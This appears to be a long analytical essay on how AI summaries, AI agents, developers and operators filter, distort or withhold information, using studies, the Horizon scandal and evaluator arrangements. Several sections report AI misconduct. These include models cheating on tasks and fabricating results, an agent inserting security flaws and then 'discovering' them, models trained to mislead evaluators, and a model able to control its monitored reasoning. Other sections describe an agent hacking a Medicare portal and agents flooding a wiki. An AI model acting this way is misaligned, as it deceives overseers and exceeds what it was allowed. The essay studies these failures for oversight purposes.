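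Roy's figures show that the lists were hard to check. They don't show whether the order was bad, because they don't compare the chatbots' choices with an editor's. Researchers could test ranking directly by hiding one serious incident in each of 100 weekly batches and counting how often it reaches the top ten.

### Summaries that claim more than the source

The evidence on summaries is much better. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. One abstract concluded that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model turned this into the claim that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for them. A doctor reading that sentence would not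 learn how long the trial lasted or that it compared the drug with a placebo.

Peters and Chin-Yee called a conclusion *generalised* if it described a whole category of people or things without a number or limit, used the present tense instead of the past, or recommended an action. Here are some of the results for 100 medical abstracts:

| Text | Generalised, after a simple request for a summary | Generalised, after a request to avoid inaccuracies |
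|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking the models for accuracy made most of them worse. The *temperature* setting controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but many consumer products don't let users change it.

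One suggested cause is training on human feedback. If raters prefer a confident, broad answer to a precise, hedged one, the model learns to drop the hedges. Models may also treat the broad claim as being as well supported as the precise one. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated sweeping scientific claims higher than both laypeople and experts did.

Some hedges are already missing from the text an AI system reads. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. A system that can't get past a journal's paywall can read only the abstract.

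Peters and Chin-Yee set a strict standard, under which a present-tense sentence could count as generalised even if it contained "may". Some of these sentences would mislead nobody. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before. The large differences between models still matter, because an operator can't assume its own system resembles the average.

News summaries have similar problems. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Problems with sourcing were the most common (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical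 radio segment as a factual source.

The rate of significant problems depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A decision-maker who tests an assistant on simple facts will therefore trust it too much on disputed ones.

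On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds of the study. Refusals also fell, from 3% of questions to 0.5%, so users less often got this signal that the system might not know the answer. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports similar results from a Polish replication. The journalists were judging how AI products used their own employers' work, which may have made them harsh. They also had no human-written answers for comparison, so the 45% can't show whether the assistants did worse than a hurried colleague would have.

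### A warning that passes through four summaries

Distortions that look small in one summary grow when another system summarises it. Suppose AI systems condense ward reports for each department, department reports for the hospital, hospital reports for the regional authority, and regional reports for the health minister. A nurse's warning that contradicts what most of her colleagues wrote is at particular risk of being lost, because a summary of many opinions can obscure a strong minority view, as *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes.

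If each of the four layers keeps the warning with a probability of 0.8, it reaches the minister with a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41.

So 59 of every 100 such warnings disappear, although nobody hides anything and each layer, tested alone, keeps four out of five.

The calculation assumes that the layers are independent, meaning that a warning that survives one layer is no more or less likely to survive the next. If the same model works at every layer, it may keep or drop the same kinds of warning each time. In the extreme case, four kinds of warning in five always get through, so the minister receives 80% of warnings instead of 41%, but never receives any of the fifth kind.

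But repeating a warning no longer helps if it is the kind the model drops. If warnings were dropped independently and five wards reported the same fault separately, the chance that at least one warning reached the minister would be 93%. With the shared blind spot, the chance is zero however many wards report the fault.

Raising each layer's probability of passing on a warning to 0.95 would get 81% of warnings through. Adding a separate channel from the ward to the minister that works 80% of the time would instead get 88% through, if the two routes fail independently. The separate channel also doesn't have to share the model's blind spot.

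### Telling people what they want to hear

Sycophancy makes a report depend on who is reading it. Ratings are again a likely cause, since people may rate an answer higher for agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then choose one to continue with. People chose the sycophantic system 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

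The largest recent experiment on how AI sycophancy affects decisions is fairly reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people problems from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, then made their decision with no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot, or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

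The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings who used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Where a problem had a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

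The extra sycophancy weakened this convergence, but the more sycophantic chatbot didn't drive people further apart than having no chatbot did. This is probably because the eight opposing arguments included some that people hadn't thought of.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reported a less favourable result. People discussed a real quarrel from their past with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated their own behaviour 1.04 points more justified and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The two findings are compatible, because a sycophantic model can be worse than a non-sycophantic one and still be better than no adviser.

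It's less clear that the reassuring result applies to the hospital director. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had read the whole problem and answered questions about it before they saw any advice, so they could think of arguments the advice left out. The director hasn't read the 300 reports, so if the system leaves out the ones that criticise her new machine, she has nothing to check its summary against.

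She can easily reduce the risk by keeping her opinion out of the request. Her staff could also submit the same files twice, saying once that she likes the machine and once that she regrets buying it. If the two summaries report different things about the machine, the cause could be her stated opinion or the normal variation between a language model's runs, so the staff would need to repeat the comparison several times.

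Researchers disagree about whether the market will make sycophancy worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time. Their participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to conflict with what the 500 preferred. People may want different things from a companion than from an adviser on a decision that affects their pay.

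### False reports of finished work

An AI agent can also misreport its own actions. An agent that repairs a payments program might run a quick check for typing errors and then tell the manager that it has tested the whole program. The program may work, but the manager will wrongly believe that all of it was tested.

An early experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed how training could encourage this. The researchers used an imperfect reward to train models on reading questions and programming tasks, and the models learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models' answers were wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators chose "unsure". Approval and correctness are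 therefore partly separate goals, and a developer that measures only approval may reward persuasive answers that are wrong.

Since then the problem has appeared in ordinary products. *Why do models task game* uses the term *task gaming* for actions that only appear to complete a task, such as writing a program that returns exactly the answers its tests look for. The post does not settle why models do this. They may be following a crude rule of thumb, or they may have misunderstood what the user wanted. Clearer instructions would be a good remedy for a misunderstanding, but not for a crude rule of thumb.

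In its documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI acknowledged cases of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", R&D World reports. METR, an independent evaluator, tried to measure Sol's abilities before release but detected so much cheating that it couldn't produce a usable figure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI blamed the model's eagerness to finish and its loose reading of instructions, and advised users to supervise it on long coding tasks. That advice leaves the checking to a reviewer who may have less information about the code than the agent has.

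Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, seems better. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports about half as many high-severity warnings as for Sol and much lower rates of fabricated work. A critical review, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, accepts that Astra improved on Sol in practice but argues that results on everyday tasks can't show that a model is better aligned in general.

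Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But it is also "less honest under pressure", because it more often follows an operator's instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low. A decision-maker usually can't see those instructions. The model may therefore be a less reliable source on subjects where the operator has an interest, even if it reports its own work more accurately.

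Very low published rates of dishonesty can understate how many tasks are affected. *Section 4a*, hugobowne's digest of Anthropic's assessment, reports that monitoring of an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, found dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. In one example, an agent inserted security flaws and then "discovered" them. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task may need hundreds. At 500 completions per task, two dishonest completions in a million could affect as many as one task in 1,000. The figure also excludes any dishonest behaviour the monitoring missed.

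### Links, records and compulsory dissent

A link to the exact source passage lets a reader check a claim in seconds. Such a link would have exposed Gemini's satirical source. But many of Roy's links didn't work. Readers also have to follow the links, and only one in four ChatGPT users say they do, according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

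Links don't show a reader what the summary left out, so the director needs a list of the files that the system didn't use. Ordinary software should produce this list from its record of which files the system opened, because if the system writes the list, the director is relying on the source she wants to check. Likewise, an operator can get evidence that a test ran from the computer that ran it instead of from the agent's report.

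The operator could also require every summary to include who disagrees, how many people disagree and what remains uncertain. A plain instruction may fail, as the request for accuracy did in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, or it may produce the same uninformative caveats every week. A stricter rule would require the system to copy each dissenting passage word for word, so that software could match it against the original. This prevents the system from inventing or softening dissent, but it still chooses which passages to copy.

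The safest version removes that choice too. If nurses mark 30 of the 300 incidents as serious, the software can forward all 30 unedited. No model can then drop a marked warning, but the director has more to read, and some nurses will start marking everything as serious.

### Training a model to admit its faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to make a model report on itself. After the main answer, the system asks the model for a *confession* that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer.

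OpenAI's researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. A model that cheated on the task keeps the reward it gained and can earn more by confessing. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences without getting the lengths right, then admitted in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement.

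OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking with tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, this is the chance of both happening together, so the share of violations that the model concealed or overlooked depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of its responses, and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

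In a more persuasive experiment, OpenAI trained the model with a weak judge that it could learn to fool. As training went on, that judge scored the main answers higher while a stronger judge scored them lower. An equally weak judge graded the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and the model eventually confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one.

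Almost all the missed confessions came from cases where the model was confused or didn't recognise its mistake. This matters a great deal for summaries, because a model that treats "the drug is safe and effective" as a fair summary of a 26-week trial has no reason to confess to dropping a caveat. Confessions are therefore more promising for catching false reports of finished work, where the model has some record of what it did, than for catching lost caveats. OpenAI also describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

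Confession training changes the same model that does the main work, which could in theory make it less capable. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by using a small add-on for honest reporting that stays off while the model produces its main answer.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared a model trained for honesty with an observer trained separately to detect several kinds of fault. The observer's average AUC was 0.907 and the honest model's was about 0.884. The honest model was better at detecting sycophancy but worse at detecting *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing the task properly (0.965 against 0.985). Its training examples came from a different model, so better-matched examples might close the gap.

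Developers also monitor the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This can expose a false report if the reasoning shows that the test never ran. Monitoring works less well if a model can control what it writes there, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best at this of the models it has tested.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

An operator could have a second model compare each summary with its source. A model can do this for every file without getting tired, and it may be the only affordable way to check millions of outputs. The value of the check depends on whether the second model makes different mistakes from the first.

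*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. It was also higher for more accurate models, so choosing the two best models doesn't guarantee an independent check.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions with four options and each gets 50 wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on two or three questions, and they give the same wrong answer about once. If the same questions are hard for both, they might both be wrong on 30 and give the same wrong answer on 20 of those. An operator that accepts every answer on which the models agree would accept 20 wrong answers instead of about one.

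Omissions are especially hard for a checker to catch, because every sentence in the summary may be true. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test of legal work, includes a summary that correctly states that a contract was void but leaves out the courts' reasoning. A legal expert rejected the summary, while the model Qwen3.5-9B accepted it. This is only one small model on one case, but it suggests a better check. The operator can ask the checker to list the important points in the source before it sees the summary, then look for each one in the summary. The operator can also delete warnings from some summaries and count how many deletions the checker notices.

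### Whether people would do better

Human staff also filter information. A ward manager may leave out a fault because she is tired, thinks it is minor, or would get the blame. The fair comparison for an AI summary is what the director would otherwise have received, which is rarely all 300 files.

Studies comparing AI summaries with human ones have had different results. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of 100 medical articles by three AI products with expert summaries from the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. But the experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might exaggerate much more. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* cites earlier studies in which people preferred AI summaries and found fewer fabrications in them than in human ones, although it says the problem is probably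 not solved.

People and models also fail differently. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the human errors included a treatment described as "inhalation of 100%", with oxygen left out. An AI model could wrongly call its summary a systematic review, a thorough search of all the research on a question. A reader will notice the missing word, but the false label makes the summary look more reliable than it is. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that models sometimes identified important weaknesses in cancer research papers that the experts had missed. The models rarely invented information, and most of their false statements were misreadings of the text.

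A hospital group could compare how faithfully its staff and its AI system report by using old files for which investigators already know which warnings proved important. Staff alone, the AI system alone, and staff using the system would each write a weekly report from the same files. Judges who didn't know who wrote each report would count the important warnings it included, the claims the files didn't support, and the false alarms. Staff should have only as much time as they get at work, and some files should contain information that embarrasses the person writing the report, because people have the most reason to filter that information.

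The judges would need about 900 warnings for each group to have an 80% chance of telling a group that keeps 85% of warnings from one that keeps 80%. This five-point difference is worth measuring because, over four independent layers, 52% of warnings reach the top at the higher rate and 41% at the lower. The hospital would have to repeat the test whenever the developer replaced the model.

The judges should also record which kinds of warning each group leaves out. Forty ward managers will rarely all omit the same kind, but a model that tends to omit one kind will do so on every ward. If the AI system kept more warnings overall but regularly left out those about staff shortages, for example, the hospital could let it write the reports and arrange for staff shortage warnings to reach the director by another route.

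## Whether developers and operators pass on bad news

Even after a nurse's warning about a fault in an AI system reaches the hospital director, patients, the regulator and other hospitals that use the system will hear of the fault only if the director or the developer tells them. Both may prefer not to. Economists have studied when a company gains by keeping quiet.

### When silence gives bad news away

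In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a company may be unable to hide bad news by saying nothing. Their argument assumes that anyone can verify what the company discloses, so the company can stay silent but cannot lie. It also assumes that the audience knows the company has the information.

Suppose a developer has tested how many of every 100 rare tumours its diagnostic system finds. The result is 90, 60 or 30, and a hospital that hasn't seen it thinks the three are equally likely. If no developer ever published such results, the hospital would expect 60, so a developer with a 90 gains by publishing. The hospital then knows that a silent developer has a 60 or a 30 and expects 45, so a developer with a 60 gains by publishing too. Only a developer with a 30 would then stay silent, so the hospital can infer the result from the silence.

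Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this reasoning fails if the audience isn't sure there is anything to disclose. Some developers may never have run the test. Write q for the chance that a developer has a result. Developers with a 90 or a 60 still publish, so the silent ones either have a 30 or have no result, and those without a result would average 60 if somebody tested them. The score that the hospital expects from a silent developer is therefore

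[(1 − q) × 60 + (q/3) × 30] / [(1 − q) + q/3].

| Chance that the developer has a result | Score the hospital expects if it hears nothing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30 |
| 90% | 37.5 |
| 50% | 52.5 |
| 10% | 58.9 |
| 0% | 60 |

At 50%, a developer whose system finds 30 tumours gets credit for 52.5. If it has never occurred to the hospital that such a test exists, the developer loses nothing by hiding the result.

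A regulator could put pressure on developers without making them publish results by requiring them to register every test before running it. Hospitals would then know which results were missing. Medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials in advance partly for this reason.

### Horizon

The Post Office, the state-owned company behind Britain's post office counters, used Horizon, a conventional (non-AI) accounting system from Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches under contract, had to cover any shortfall Horizon showed in their accounts. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself.

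Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, chaired the public Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry. In the first volume of its report (2025), he found that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the company "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

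A note in the inquiry's evidence describes a 2010 meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff about a bug that had affected dozens of branches. Staff worried that wide knowledge of the bug would lead branches to blame Horizon for other shortfalls and could affect court cases in progress. That autumn, a jury convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress, of stealing about £74,000. Her defence had argued that Horizon was unreliable, but the Post Office did not tell her lawyers about the bug.

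The court had little reason to infer from the Post Office's silence that something was wrong. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and the defence couldn't ask for the records of a bug it had never heard of. Many sub-postmasters told the inquiry that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having such problems. Each therefore had evidence that the computer might be wrong but couldn't tell that hundreds of others had the same evidence.

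In 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that its expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. People those courts had convicted did not see the advice until 2020, during their appeals. By then, about 550 sub-postmasters had won a High Court case against the Post Office. Their experts in that case had obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over.

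The government continued Robodebt after a tribunal identified the error. The courts in the Horizon cases could not have identified the bugs, because the organisations that knew about them also supplied the evidence.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, from which Information Age compiled a timeline:

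| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, rates the impact as low and takes the portal offline | 88 |
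| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Nobody outside OpenAI knew about the breach for the first 83 days. OpenAI itself took up to 54 days to notice it, then waited at least another 29 before telling anyone. The company attributed that wait to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody at the agency opened the email for almost 36 hours.

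The government then filtered the news too. Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. A briefing for the minister described the incident as "low impact", with likely media interest but no regulatory implications. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the government body set up to deal with such risks, heard nothing until day nine. By then a member of the minister's staff had suggested telling it, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

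The low rating was reasonable as a measure of damage. The agent had seen aggregate statistics and file names, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles later called the information "not particularly sensitive", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*. But Marles also said the breach was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to Australian government systems. A rating based only on damage leaves out that fact, which mattered most to the people deciding AI policy.

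McDonald said his team hadn't contacted the institute sooner because it first wanted to verify and contain the problem. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its own delay. Each organisation checked the facts before passing them on, and the delays added up.

At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if the company had not reported it (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Nobody would have taken OpenAI's silence as a sign of bad news, because nobody outside the company knew there was anything to report. After OpenAI reported the breach, the government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the company had committed a crime.

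A company that cared only about its own costs would report an incident if

cost of reporting < chance that someone else finds it × cost of exposure.

If reporting a problem costs a company $10 million and exposure after a cover-up costs $50 million, the company reports only when the chance of discovery is above 20%. A government can encourage reporting by making discovery more likely, punishing concealment more severely or treating prompt reports leniently. The US aviation regulator, for example, generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a system run by NASA.

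Outsiders sometimes find incidents that developers have not disclosed. In September 2026, researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a disused German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). These posts were on a public website, but most of what agents do inside a company leaves no public trace.

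### What an evaluator agrees to leave out

An outside evaluator can examine what the public cannot, but only with the company's permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR is unusually open about the conditions attached to that permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

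The other terms were weaker. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its information. Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also had a "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions, because it depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

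Some of these choices would be sensible in any report, since an evaluator shouldn't publish a criticism it can't defend. Letting companies withdraw silently is harder to justify, because it recreates the situation that Dye described. A reader sees four names and can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left when the findings looked bad. If METR had published the list of participants at the start, any withdrawal would have been visible.

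### Reasons for keeping something back

Organisations also have legitimate reasons to withhold information, such as security. The flaw in the Medicare portal remained open until 15 September, so a public announcement in August could have helped other attackers. But that risk did not justify withholding the information from the agency that ran the portal, since only the agency could fix the flaw.

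Privacy can also justify withholding material, since an incident report may include a customer's conversations or a patient's record. An organisation can usually remove these details and still explain what went wrong. Legal privilege, which keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential, can cover much more. According to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, Services Australia received 18 freedom of information requests for its privacy impact assessments between 2020 and a recent audit. It refused 14 on grounds of privilege, and only one of the 18 succeeded.

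Trade secrets are a harder case, because the details that a rival could copy are often the ones an evaluator needs. For example, knowing how much computing power went into a model helps a reader judge how capable it might be. Trade secrets can also keep good news hidden. Suppose that in the tumour example everyone knows the test took place, but publishing the result reveals secrets worth 20 points to the developer. If the hospital expects a score of 45 from silent developers, a developer with a 60 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with only 40. The hospital then can't tell a middling system from a bad one.

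The last reason is that the facts may be uncertain. A false alarm can waste an agency's time and needlessly damage a company's reputation. Establishing the facts can also take a huge amount of work. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. It has notified more than 100 organisations, according to Information Age. Kwon nevertheless concluded that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). In an early notice, the company can state what it knows, what it doesn't know and when it will write again. The recipient can then decide how much precaution to take given the uncertainty.

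### Outside reviews of unredacted reports

A company can let an outsider read the full version of a report and tell the public whether the cuts matter. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a report on *sabotage risk*, the danger that its models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the redactions by four tests:

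- how much Anthropic had removed, and of what kind
- whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public
- whether the cuts struck a fair balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's
- whether anything removed was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions small, properly marked and justified on balance. It recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the redacted evidence about how much more capable its newer models were. In response, Anthropic mentioned in the public version that it had shared an estimate and some details with METR. The estimate and details stayed redacted, which METR considered appropriate.

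Besides checking the redactions, METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had put no pressure on the model to make its written-out reasoning look harmless. Anthropic first replied that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic could have given a wrong first answer without anyone lying, and the public would probably not have found out if METR hadn't asked for details.

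Other checks were limited. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. If one employee in ten knew of a problem and employees spoke freely, interviewing one at random would have a 10% chance of revealing it, and interviewing 20 would have an 88% chance. When METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report, Anthropic said it had received no reports that it was breaking its safety policy in relation to sabotage. METR could not independently verify some of Anthropic's estimates of computing power. A confidentiality agreement also gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, though Anthropic changed nothing.

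METR has since been more critical. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but considered several supporting claims weak and noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk that its models could automate research, and found that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

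In all three reviews, METR accepted the company's main conclusion. But it also published the survey error and called the evidence inadequate, so the companies probably did not pick a lenient reviewer. A better test will come when METR thinks a model is too dangerous and the developer disagrees.

The May review also exposed a limit of redaction rules. Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, but it contained no specific redactions for METR to assess. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR did not examine whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. Readers can see where a passage has been redacted, but only someone who has seen the evidence can tell when a company has left it out from the start.

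### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Amodei wanted the evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

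Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Another evaluator, SecureBio, which reviews the risk of biological weapons, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

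Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't remove its examiners, because they work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them.

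OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The projects are short, the assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also consider the terms a retreat.

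Under an unusual rule in Apollo's terms, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule would apply, for example, if an engineer said that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company the first chance to block an embarrassing fact. Apollo's right to report the refusal matters a great deal because it lets readers know that there was something to disclose.

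Money can weaken an evaluator's independence too. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits that bring their own funding avoid this conflict, but they still need the company to invite them back.

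Even an evaluator with full access and freedom to publish can report only what it finds. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about situations other than the ones tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

### Employees who speak up

Employees often know about a problem before evaluators do. In the Horizon case, former Fujitsu engineer Richard Roll told the BBC in 2015 that staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. He later gave evidence in the High Court.

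In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and an outsider can't tell who is right. But Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, the dismissals have made outside evaluation less effective, whatever the reason for them.

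California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers who are employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports.

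These protections have gaps. A private evaluator such as METR isn't on the list of recipients, so an engineer who confides in one takes a greater risk than if she wrote to the attorney general. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. An engineer who had known about the Medicare breach in July would have struggled to show that it met that standard. Companies could address these gaps by stating in their contracts with evaluators that any employee can speak to the evaluators about safety without punishment.

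### Deadlines and legal duties

In September, OpenAI set itself deadlines in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which prevent it from investigating indefinitely. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Any employee can now flag a case, and senior safety staff decide whether to investigate further.

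| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Voluntary, since September 2026 | 6 working days, or 12 after a minor investigation; none for complex cases | The public |
| California's Act | In force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
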